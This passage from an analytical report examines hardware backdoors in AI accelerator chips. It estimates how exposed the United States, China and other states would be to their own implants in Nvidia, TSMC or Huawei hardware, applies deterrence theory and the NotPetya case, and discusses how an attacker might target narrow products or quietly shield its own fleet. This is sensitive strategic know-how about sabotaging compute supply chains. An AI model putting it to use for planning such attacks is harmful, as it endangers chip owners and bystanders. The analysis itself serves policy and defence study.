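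Nvidia had a commercial interest in making this argument. Tom's Hardware reports that having to stop selling H20s lowered its revenue forecast by about $8 billion, and it was hoping to resume those sales. Its denial is therefore weak evidence about what is in its chips. But its point about trust does not depend on its credibility. NIST, which had less to gain, withdrew its support for Dual_EC in 2014 because it "no longer had full trust" in the assumptions behind the algorithm's security, as Bloomberg reported.

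It is hard to tell how much the dispute hurt Nvidia's sales. By August 2026 the company was assuming no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, but export restrictions and China's support for its own chipmakers could explain that without any fear of backdoors. Smugglers still found Chinese buyers for Nvidia chips after the summons, so a government's distrust may not stop companies from buying.

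Lost trust in a supplier harms the attacker only if the supplier is on the attacker's side. If the United States put an implant in Nvidia's chips, it would risk damaging one of its most valuable companies. If China did it, discovery of the implant might drive customers to Huawei, though Chinese companies that used Nvidia chips would still have to decide whether to replace them.

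## Whose AI clusters depend on the same foundry

How much of this harm an attacker risks depends mainly on how many of its own side's chips carry the implant. An implant goes into a particular product, and the United States and China own quite different mixes of products. An attacker who sabotaged chips made at TSMC would therefore not necessarily sabotage its own side's, even though TSMC makes chips for nearly every leading AI developer and unknowingly made some for Huawei.

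### Four chip designers on one process

In 2026 the main American AI accelerators are converging on N3, TSMC's family of 3-nanometre processes. AMD's MI350 and Google's TPUv7 already use it. According to Chiam and colleagues, Nvidia is switching to N3 with its Rubin chips and Amazon with Trainium3, and AMD will use it for parts of the MI400, whose computing dies will use a newer process. Meta is following with its own accelerator, in smaller numbers.

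Until this year, most of N3's output was chips for phones and PCs. AI products will take just under 60 per cent of it in 2026. These include accelerators, some of the switches that connect them, and Nvidia's Vera processor, which works alongside Rubin.

TSMC's customers have few alternatives. Samsung has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain and won work on two Tesla chips, though TSMC will make those chips as well. Intel has the American government's backing. Chiam and colleagues think shortages at TSMC may push more customers towards Samsung and Intel, but TSMC still has a clear technical lead.

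Each product has its own masks, even on a shared process, so an insider who wanted to reach the newest Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips would have to tamper with four layouts undetected. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of discovery (an invented figure), the chance of at least one being discovered would be about 34 per cent.

Convergence probably helps an attacker a little. An engineer who specialises in one process may work on several customers' products, and may be able to use what they learn from one layout on the next.

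A shared component would let an attacker reach several companies' products at once. Besides the licensed circuit blocks discussed earlier, the obvious one is high-bandwidth memory. Most of it comes from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). An implant in one of SK Hynix's memory dies could end up in any accelerator that used that die, whoever designed the rest of the chip. It would not spread to Micron's memory, which has its own design and masks. Network switches can also be shared, since a cloud company can use the same model of switch with different accelerators. A corrupted switch might disrupt the accelerators' work without altering the accelerators themselves.

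### Who owns the world's AI chips

Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Nvidia had made about half of all AI chips sold by then, and they supplied just over 66 per cent of the capacity in use. (The earlier calculation for China assumed 60 per cent. The higher figure would raise the spillover by less than one percentage point.)

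Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. This figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Adding Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips raises China's share to between 8 and 9 per cent.

Other estimates go by where the chips are, not who owns them.

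| Estimate | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership, end of 2025 | 71% (five companies only) | Just over 5%, without smuggled chips |
| Where capacity sold since 2022 ended up | 72% | About 10% |
| Share of capacity, 2025–26 | About 75% | 15% |

The second row comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and draws on customs records and estimates of China's own production. Its American figure nearly matches the one above it by coincidence, since the five companies own data centres abroad and other American companies, such as SpaceX and CoreWeave, own many chips at home. The third row comes from a chart by the bank MUFG, *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026). The chart cites Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, so it isn't independent evidence, and it doesn't explain why its figure for China is so much higher.

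All these shares can change quickly because most computing capacity was sold recently. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, roughly 60 per cent of all the capacity ever sold is less than a year old. An implant in every Nvidia chip sold over one year could therefore be in about 40 per cent of the world's capacity by the end of that year. If growth continued and no newer chips contained the implant, that share would fall to about 6 per cent two years later.

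### TSMC's dies in Huawei's chips

Huawei's Ascend accelerators are supposed to be China's alternative to chips from TSMC. TSMC made the original Ascend 910 until September 2020, when American restrictions ended the arrangement. Huawei then redesigned the chip so that SMIC, China's leading foundry, could make it. But Huawei kept getting dies from TSMC through shell companies.

According to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), the scheme came to light when investigators took Huawei's chips apart and found that the dies matched those TSMC had officially made for Sophgo, a Chinese company. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and told the authorities. It maintains that it followed the rules.

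The usual estimate of the stockpile, more than 2 million dies, comes from government officials who spoke to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS calculated that this was enough for 1 million Ascend 910C accelerators, at two dies each. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* accepted that Huawei had stockpiled dies but argued that the 910C had a single computing die, which SMIC made.

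Later evidence contradicts Tom's Hardware on who made the dies. In October 2025 the research firm TechInsights took apart several 910Cs and concluded that TSMC had made their dies, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). It also found older memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. This confirms that at least some 910Cs depended on foreign factories, but not the figure of 2 million, which still rests on what officials told CSIS.

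If the officials were right, a large part of China's "domestic" capacity may have come from Taiwan. CSIS's industry sources said about 75 per cent of 910Cs survived packaging, which would leave 750,000 working accelerators. On paper, each has about three-quarters of an H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so together they would match about 570,000 H100s. That is over 60 per cent of the 904,000 H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese suppliers. The two figures are based on different measures of speed, and Huawei may not have packaged every die, so the real share could be much lower.

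These dies would have been an unusually good target for an attacker who wanted to reach China without harming the United States, because they had their own masks and no American company was buying them. An attacker inside TSMC would have seen Sophgo's name on the order instead of Huawei's, but Sophgo was also Chinese, so that would have mattered only to an attacker targeting Huawei specifically.

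### How many H200s reached China

China also depends on TSMC through Nvidia's chips. After the American government agreed in December 2025 to allow exports of the H200, Chinese companies asked for far more chips than they have received.

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies applied for | 3.4 million |
| The US approved, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
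| Delivered to mainland China | About 10,000 each for several large companies |

The first two figures come from records that a House of Representatives committee released in November, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). They cover the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. The other two cover only H200s and come from unnamed sources quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. If "several" companies means five, about 50,000 H200s had arrived, equal to 2.5 per cent of the 2 million H100e that China had at the end of 2025.

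Nvidia's accounts suggest that it had not yet sold most of the chips in Hong Kong. It reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cautions that not all of this was necessarily for H200s. Even if all of it was, and each chip cost only $20,000, Nvidia would have sold 120,000 H200s.

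Beijing held up most deliveries. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports that China's main planning agency approves each purchase separately, and that state-funded data centres may not use foreign accelerators. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, without explaining why.

The licences put H200s bound for China on a separate route, since each chip must pass through the United States for third-party testing. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that this requirement made Chinese officials worry about hidden vulnerabilities. Nvidia also turned to Amkor to package H200s for China, according to Chiam and colleagues.

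Nobody has produced evidence of tampering during testing or packaging. But Beijing's worry makes sense, because both stages handle China's chips separately from everyone else's. Someone at the testing site could in principle add or swap parts in Chinese chips alone, and Amkor could have done the same while packaging them. The die would be the wrong place for such an implant, because American H100s and H200s use the same one.

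### How exposed each attacker would be

The table below estimates how exposed four kinds of attacker would be to their own attack. It assumes the broadest attack discussed so far, an implant in every Nvidia chip in use at the end of 2025. The figures are derived from Epoch AI's data, except for those in the last row, which are invented. Like the earlier figures for China, they are upper limits.

| Attacker | Own exposure (estimate) | Implanted capacity on its own territory (estimate) | A choice that would lower its exposure |
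|---|---|---|---|
| The United States, through a chip designer | 60 to 68% | 9 to 10 million H100e | Tamper only with products made for China |
| China, through a foundry insider | 44 to 55% | 0.9 to 1.1 million H100e | Tamper with TPUs or Trainium chips |
| An American ally | 68 to 100% of its own chips, or about two-thirds if it counts America's | Under 1 million H100e, even for the whole EU | Tamper only with products made for China |
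| A state with little AI computing capacity | Up to 100% | 5,000 H100e (invented) | Hardly needs one |

Nvidia's share of American capacity is probably between about 60 and 68 per cent, depending on where the other companies' chips are. The United States has about 72 per cent of the world's 20 million H100e, or 14.4 million. If all the TPUs, Trainium chips and other non-Nvidia accelerators outside China were in the United States, Nvidia would supply about 60 per cent of American capacity and all the capacity of America's allies. If these chips were spread evenly over every country except China, Nvidia's share would be about 68 per cent in each of those countries.

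An American agency working through a designer could avoid nearly all of this exposure by choosing an export product and keeping the implant out of the shared die. The roughly 60,000 H20s that Nvidia sold outside China equal about 9,000 H100e. Even if all of them had gone to American data centres, they would make up less than 0.1 per cent of American capacity.

A newer product might give it a much larger opportunity. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. The card is less powerful and complies with export rules. How much an implant in it would expose the United States depends on whether American customers buy the same card or others with the same die.

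China is exposed because it has bought and smuggled in so many Nvidia chips. It could avoid that exposure by sabotaging TPUs or Trainium chips instead, since Epoch AI's count of Chinese-owned chips includes neither. Chinese companies that rented TPUs abroad might still use implanted ones, though. Sabotaging Rubin chips would be nearly as safe for China, because Nvidia is not allowed to sell them there and any in the country would have to be smuggled.

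China could still suffer if the discovery of an implant stopped production at TSMC. The foundry's other customers make phones, cars and computers, many of them in China. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. The estimate is for a crisis over Taiwan and a break in trade, not a trojan, so it is only a rough guide to what a shutdown might do.

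An American ally is in the worst position of the four. It has few AI chips of its own, probably almost all from Nvidia, and its companies and ministries rent many more from American cloud companies. An implant that did little damage at home could still cut off services it needs from abroad. The ally also has more to lose diplomatically, because most of the implanted chips would belong to its protector. In MUFG's chart, the whole EU has under 5 per cent of the world's capacity, and the United States has about 75 per cent.

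The last row shows why a percentage can mislead. Suppose a small, isolated state owns 5,000 H100e, all in Nvidia chips. Its exposure would be 100 per cent, higher than America's, but the United States would have roughly 2,000 times as much implanted capacity. The small state could do without its chips, or replace them all for about $165 million at the price on the Shanghai customs forms, if anybody would sell them to it.

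### What changes as China makes its own chips

China is now trying to rely on its own factories. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated that Huawei and Nvidia each had about 40 per cent of China's AI chip market by value in 2025, according to ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов*. A year earlier, Huawei's share had been a third of Nvidia's. Bernstein expected Nvidia's share in 2026 to fall to about 8 per cent if H200 sales were blocked, or 30 to 35 per cent if they went ahead.

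SMIC makes Huawei's latest accelerator, the Ascend 950PR. Huawei aims to produce about 750,000 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at about half an H100, so 750,000 would add about 375,000 H100e to China's capacity. The table shows how that would change Nvidia's share. As before, the calculation excludes older legal imports. It also excludes new smuggling, production by other Chinese chipmakers and the retirement of existing chips.

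| | China's capacity | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 2.0 million H100e | 44% |
| Huawei meets its target and China gets no new Nvidia chips | 2.4 million H100e | 37% |
| Huawei meets its target and the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong also enter | 3.0 million H100e | 50% |

The last column would be China's own exposure if China had planted an implant in every Nvidia chip, or America's coverage of China if the United States had planted it. As China switches to its own chips, its exposure to implants in Western chips and the reach of an American implant into China fall by the same amount, while America's own exposure doesn't change.

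The effect on a new implant would be larger. An American implant designed today could reach China only through future purchases. If legal sales ended for good, it could reach Chinese users only in smuggled chips or in chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Implants planted years ago would lose their value more slowly. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically appears about 3.9 years after the chip's release. Owners can also keep using old chips to run finished models.

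The separation is far from complete. Blablová and Rahman studied 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that over 90 per cent had been trained on Western hardware. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, worked with Huawei to adapt its V4 model to Ascend chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies still do much of their training on Nvidia chips. According to a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed is genuine, its founder said he wanted 200,000 Huawei accelerators to train a frontier model and got 16,000.

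To put an implant in the new Ascend chips, an attacker would have to get into SMIC, Huawei or one of their suppliers. An American agency would probably find this harder than working with an American designer, but if it succeeded, very little of the implanted capacity would be outside China. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports that Eric Xu, who heads Huawei, says the company has a limited number of foreign customers and puts Chinese ones first. American export rules also make it risky for companies anywhere to use Huawei's AI chips, so the United States would have almost no exposure.

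China could reduce its exposure further by giving up foreign memory, but it would lose a great deal of computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory, that share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028.

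## Whether the risk of self-harm restrains an attacker

China is reducing its exposure to implants in Western chips by making its own chips. But exposure restrains an attacker only if the attacker expects to be harmed and cares enough about that harm to hold back. The claim that the risk of self-harm restrains attackers therefore has to be tested premise by premise for particular attackers.

### Testing the four premises

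The first premise, that the attacker cannot confine the implant, is wrong about custom chips such as Google's TPUs, so an attacker who wants to hurt Google can choose those. It is also wrong about products made for one export market, if the attacker waits until packaging. The premise is more plausible for an attacker who wants to reach most of the leading AI developers at once. That requires going through Nvidia's standard accelerators, and there is no known way to put an implant in large numbers of those while keeping it from everyone else.

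The second premise, that the attacker's side uses the same chips, is false for a country with hardly any AI data centres. But a country that doesn't use the implanted product now may buy it later. Suppose a Chinese agent had put an implant in the H200 in 2024, when American rules kept that chip out of China. Within about two years, Chinese companies were applying for millions of H200s and similar chips. To stop them, the agent's superiors would have had to give a reason.

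The third premise is that carrying the implant does harm. The main objection is that a dormant implant locked with a secret key seems harmless to its carrier. The best reply is that its discovery would still do harm. How much that harm matters depends on how likely anyone is to find the implant while the chips are in service. The better hidden an implant is, the less its makers have to fear discovery, so the risk of self-harm does least to deter attackers from using the implants that defenders would find hardest to deal with.

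The fourth premise is that the attacker cares enough about the harm to hold back. This assumes the attacker acts like a single person who weighs all the consequences. In a government, the agency that plans the sabotage may get the credit while someone else pays for the replacement chips. Research on cyber attacks provides the best evidence that governments can still weigh such consequences.

### Nye on entanglement

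The political scientist Joseph Nye's article *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (winter 2016–17) lists four things that can dissuade a cyber attacker: the threat of punishment, good defences, norms and what he calls entanglement. Two countries are entangled when they depend on each other so much that a successful attack by one would seriously harm both. Unlike punishment, entanglement doesn't require the victim to find out who attacked, because the attack itself harms the attacker. This matters for hardware trojans, since an investigator who found one might never learn who planted it.

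Nye's main example is from 2009, when the Chinese military urged the government to sell some of its huge dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. China's central bank pointed out that the sale would be very costly for China, and the government sided with the bank.

This is a good reply to the objection about divided governments, but it worked because the central bank knew about the proposal. Perhaps only twenty people would know about a planned trojan, probably none of whom run a data centre, so the officials most likely to object would be left out. Nye himself notes that the Chinese military's cyber units may see the drawbacks and risks of an attack differently from the country's economic agencies.

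Nye accepts that entanglement has other limits. Precise attacks on minor economic targets might cause little direct blowback, and North Korea has too few ties to the world economy to lose much. Leaders also miscalculate, as most European leaders did in 1914 when they expected a short war. Nye replies that such failures do not show that interdependence never restrains anyone. In *Deterrence in cyberspace*, published in The Strategist, he repeats that entanglement can change the calculations of a major state such as China.

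### Farrell and Newman on the power of hubs

In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by connecting to whatever everyone else already uses. They reject the view that these networks make countries depend on each other more or less equally, and cite Nye's claim as an example of it. A state with legal power over a hub, and agencies able to use that power, can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. The United States and its allies can do both with SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international transfers.

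Farrell and Newman studied finance and the internet, but the AI chip industry also has hubs, including Nvidia and TSMC, and American export restrictions use them as chokepoints. In Farrell and Newman's view, a state can exploit its rivals' dependence on a shared network, while Nye expects a state's own dependence to restrain it.

The two accounts conflict less over trojans than they seem to. In Farrell and Newman's cases, the state leaves the hub working for everyone else. For example, other banks can keep using SWIFT after one loses access. An implant in a shared chip, however, damages the hub's own product. The United States has the most power over Nvidia and also owns most of its chips, so it has the best opportunity to plant a broad implant and the most to lose from it. It can also harm a rival with less harm to itself by refusing to sell it chips.

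Farrell and Newman also describe a harm that builds more slowly, as states that feel threatened by a hub start to leave it. When the United States moved to cut the Chinese telecom company ZTE off from global supply chains, Beijing apparently began a major review of its reliance on foreign chipmakers. The discovery of an American implant would give many other countries the same reason to leave. Farrell and Newman think the greatest danger to American power over these networks would come from European allies, which are best able to build alternatives.

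### A simple decision rule

Whether self-harm restrains a particular attacker depends on how its possible gain compares with its possible loss. As a first approximation, the attacker gains from going ahead when:

*cG* > *qeL*

- *c* is coverage, the share of the target's computing capacity that carries the implant.
- *G* is the value to the attacker of hitting all the target's capacity.
- *e* is own exposure, the share of its own side's capacity that carries the implant.
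- *q* is the chance that carrying the implant does harm.
- *L* is the attacker's loss if the harm hits its own side's whole fleet.

The left side is the gain, and the right side is the expected loss. The attacker changes its mind when *q* rises above *cG* ÷ *eL*.

The table applies this to an implant in every Nvidia chip in use at the end of 2025. The coverage and exposure figures for the United States and China are the earlier estimates, using 64 per cent, the midpoint of the American range. The values of *G* and *L* are invented, and *G* is 100 for every attacker.

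| Attacker and target | *c* | *e* | *L* | Gain (*cG*) | Loss if harm is certain (*eL*) | Holds back if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States against China | 0.44 | 0.64 | 700 | 44 | 448 | 9.8% |
| China against the United States | 0.64 | 0.44 | 300 | 64 | 132 | 48% |
| A small state against the United States | 0.64 | 1 | 1 | 64 | 1 | Never |

America's *L* is 700 because its fleet is about seven times as large as China's. China's *L* is 300, on the assumption that China would struggle to replace lost chips and so would value them highly. The small state has very few chips to lose.

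The United States would hold back if it thought the chance of harming itself was more than about 10 per cent over six years, or 1.7 per cent a year. In the earlier example, the chance of losing a secret key within six years was 26 per cent, which would stop the United States but not China if a stolen key meant losing every implanted chip. The small state has the highest exposure of the three, yet it would go ahead even if it were certain to lose every chip it had. Nye quotes Michael Hayden, the former NSA director, making a similar point about cyber attacks. Hayden worried less about China doing catastrophic damage than about renegade smaller states with nothing to lose.

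China's result depends heavily on the invented value of *L*. If China valued its chips strictly by the size of its fleet, as in the American row, its *L* would be about 14, and even certain self-harm would not deter it from attacking.

The rule also leaves a lot out:

- **Failure.** An implant may not work. If it has only a 50 per cent chance of working, the American threshold falls from 9.8 to 4.9 per cent.
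- **Other costs.** The attacker has to pay for access to the foundry and may face retaliation.
- **The link between exposure and risk.** The rule treats *q* and *e* as independent, but a more widespread implant gives more people a chance to find it.
- **Uneven losses.** Losing half a fleet might be much more or much less than half as bad as losing all of it.
- **Bystanders.** Harm to third parties counts for nothing unless the attacker cares about them.

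### NotPetya

The best-documented test of whether the risk of self-harm restrains an attacker is NotPetya, destructive software that spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and also damaged companies in Russia. It looked like ransomware but was meant mainly to disrupt, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*. The UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* names the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, as almost certainly responsible.

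The attackers sent out NotPetya in an update to M.E.Doc, a tax accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used. It then spread between machines with the help of EternalBlue, an exploit stolen from the NSA. CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, from a NATO-affiliated research centre, reports that 80 per cent of the affected systems were in Ukraine.

The financial damage was far less concentrated. Tom Johansmeyer, writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, uses an estimate of $10 billion worldwide, with at most $560 million of it in Ukraine. On those figures, about 94 per cent of the damage was outside the target country. Much of it fell on a few multinationals, such as the drug company Merck and the delivery company FedEx.

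Johansmeyer also made a rough estimate of Russia's own losses. Two large Western victims, Merck and the shipping company Maersk, lost between 0.65 and 1 per cent of a year's revenue after insurance. At the same rates, the biggest Russian victims, the oil company Rosneft and the bank Sberbank, would have lost $880 million to $1.4 billion. But both kept operating, so he took about a fifth of the lower figure. He then added an allowance for smaller victims and got $245 million.

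Johansmeyer admits that choosing a fifth is arbitrary. Even if Russia's true loss were three times as high, it would be less than 0.05 per cent of the country's annual economic output, and he concludes that the damage was too small to change Russia's strategy. On his central figures, Russia lost about 44 cents for every dollar of damage to Ukraine. A government that badly wanted to hurt Ukraine might have accepted that loss even if it had known about it in advance.

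Nobody has publicly shown what the attackers expected. Maschmeyer, a political scientist who studied five Russian cyber operations against Ukraine, argues that NotPetya became so large because its makers lost control of it. They spent about six months on it, compared with 31 months for the second of two attacks on Ukraine's power grid. A Lawfare review of his work also calls the worldwide damage a mistake. British officials said NotPetya spread through trusted networks rather than widely over the internet, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Foreign Office minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*. The attackers may therefore have expected it to stay mostly inside Ukrainian companies and overlooked how many company networks cross borders.

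But they could have been more selective. WeLiveSecurity's *Analysis of TeleBots cunning backdoor* (2017) explains that every organisation doing business in Ukraine has a unique legal number, which the attackers could use to identify exactly who was running the altered program. They still released software that spread beyond the machines they had chosen. Britain blamed its "indiscriminate design", and the White House called it "reckless and indiscriminate", according to The Express Tribune's *US, Britain blame Russia for 'NotPetya' ransomware attack*. Both governments were accusing a rival, but their description fits how NotPetya spread.

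The most likely explanation is that the attackers accepted some harm outside Ukraine and underestimated how much there would be. Russia's losses may not have worried them much, since the GRU did not have to pay for Rosneft's repairs.

BadRabbit, another attack on Ukraine that Maschmeyer attributes to Russian-sponsored hackers, followed later in 2017. Johansmeyer reports that it hit Russia hard. Maschmeyer rates its spread as controlled and its scale as low, so the attackers may have learned to be careful, but apparently not enough to spare Russia.

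NotPetya is an imperfect guide to trojans, because an implant cannot copy itself into other chips. Someone planning an implant could estimate exposure in advance from sales data, and resale would change that estimate slowly. It is harder to judge whether anyone will find the implant. NotPetya's victims could also restore any machines they had backed up, whereas owners of an implanted chip may have to replace it.

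### Protecting one's own fleet in secret

An attacker could try to avoid the dilemma by removing the danger from its own side's machines while leaving it in everyone else's. The three main ways to do this all require telling more people about the implant.

If only some batches carry the implant, the attacker's side can avoid those batches. Somebody then has to tell the buyers which lots or factories to refuse, and the supplier's staff have to fill the orders accordingly. Shipping records would show that these buyers received only clean batches. If half of all batches were clean, a customer placing 20 orders at random would have about a one in a million chance of that. The pattern may go unnoticed while the implant is secret, but an investigator who found the implant would quickly want to know which customers had received only clean chips.

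The second method is to buy a different product. Private companies choose chips for their price, speed and software, so a government would have to order them to switch or pay them to. Some governments could hide the reason. Beijing already bars state-funded data centres from using foreign accelerators, and the ban would look much the same if it were meant to protect them from a Chinese implant. Washington would find it harder to explain why American companies should stop buying Nvidia's chips. Avoiding a product is ambiguous evidence of an implant in any case, because, as Farrell and Newman point out, states that fear becoming targets also try to cut themselves off from shared networks.

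The third method is a quiet fix, such as an update that blocks the command that triggers the implant. Engineers would have to write and test it, and the chip designer would probably have to approve it. Sending it to every customer would protect the target too, as Microsoft's patch against EternalBlue was available to America's rivals. Sending it only to friendly customers would leave two versions of the same file in circulation, and anyone with both could compare them.

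The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know the secret. If each person independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10 per cent with 20 people and about 63 per cent with 200.

Protection can backfire, as these invented figures show. Suppose the United States protects half of its implanted chips, which reduces *e* from 0.64 to 0.32, but must tell 180 more people in order to do so. If a leak caused the full harm, the expected loss from one year's risk of a leak would rise from about 43 to 142, because the higher chance of a leak outweighs the lower exposure. The gain from the attack is only 44, so the attack would go from barely worthwhile to clearly not worthwhile. Protection makes more sense if a few people can arrange it, or if an existing policy already keeps the chips out.

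A victim can also harm an unidentified attacker. Nye notes that the victim of an anonymous cyber attack can publish the attacker's code, so that everyone fixes the flaw it exploits and an expensive tool becomes worthless. Publishing a hardware trojan would not disable it, but the attacker's side would have to replace its own affected chips. If that side had already protected them, the victim would have a good clue to who was responsible.

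### Stopping attacks or changing them

The decision rule compares one attack with doing nothing, but an attacker deterred from using a broad implant may choose a narrower one. In the American example, an implant in every Nvidia chip is worth 44 minus 448*q*. An implant only in the H20 would have covered about 11 per cent of China's capacity and exposed less than 0.1 per cent of America's, so it would have been worth about 11 whatever the value of *q*. The United States would do better with the narrow implant once *q* passed about 7 per cent, and would still gain from it when *q* was too high for the broad one to be worthwhile.

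China could target a different product instead. If all of Google's TPUs were in the United States, an implant in every one would cover up to 28 per cent of American capacity, with almost no exposure for China. With the values in the table, this would serve China better than an implant in every Nvidia chip if *q* exceeded about 27 per cent.

The risk of self-harm therefore gives large AI powers a reason to avoid broad implants, but they could still target each other's chips with narrow ones. Avoiding broad implants protects many bystanders and may protect part of the target, since an American switch to a narrow implant would cut coverage of China from 44 to 11 per cent. The risk can also prevent an attack entirely if the attacker has no workable alternative. A narrow implant may need more accomplices, and a suitable product may not exist. An implant confined to the H20 would also have had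 to be added at packaging or later, where tampering is easier to find.

How much an attacker gives up by switching from fleet-wide to selective implants depends on what it wants. A thief after model weights may give up nothing, since tampering with a single delivery could be enough. A saboteur who wants to cripple a rival's whole fleet needs implants in a large share of its chips. Fear of self-harm is most likely to stop that saboteur if the rival mostly uses the same chips as the saboteur's own side.
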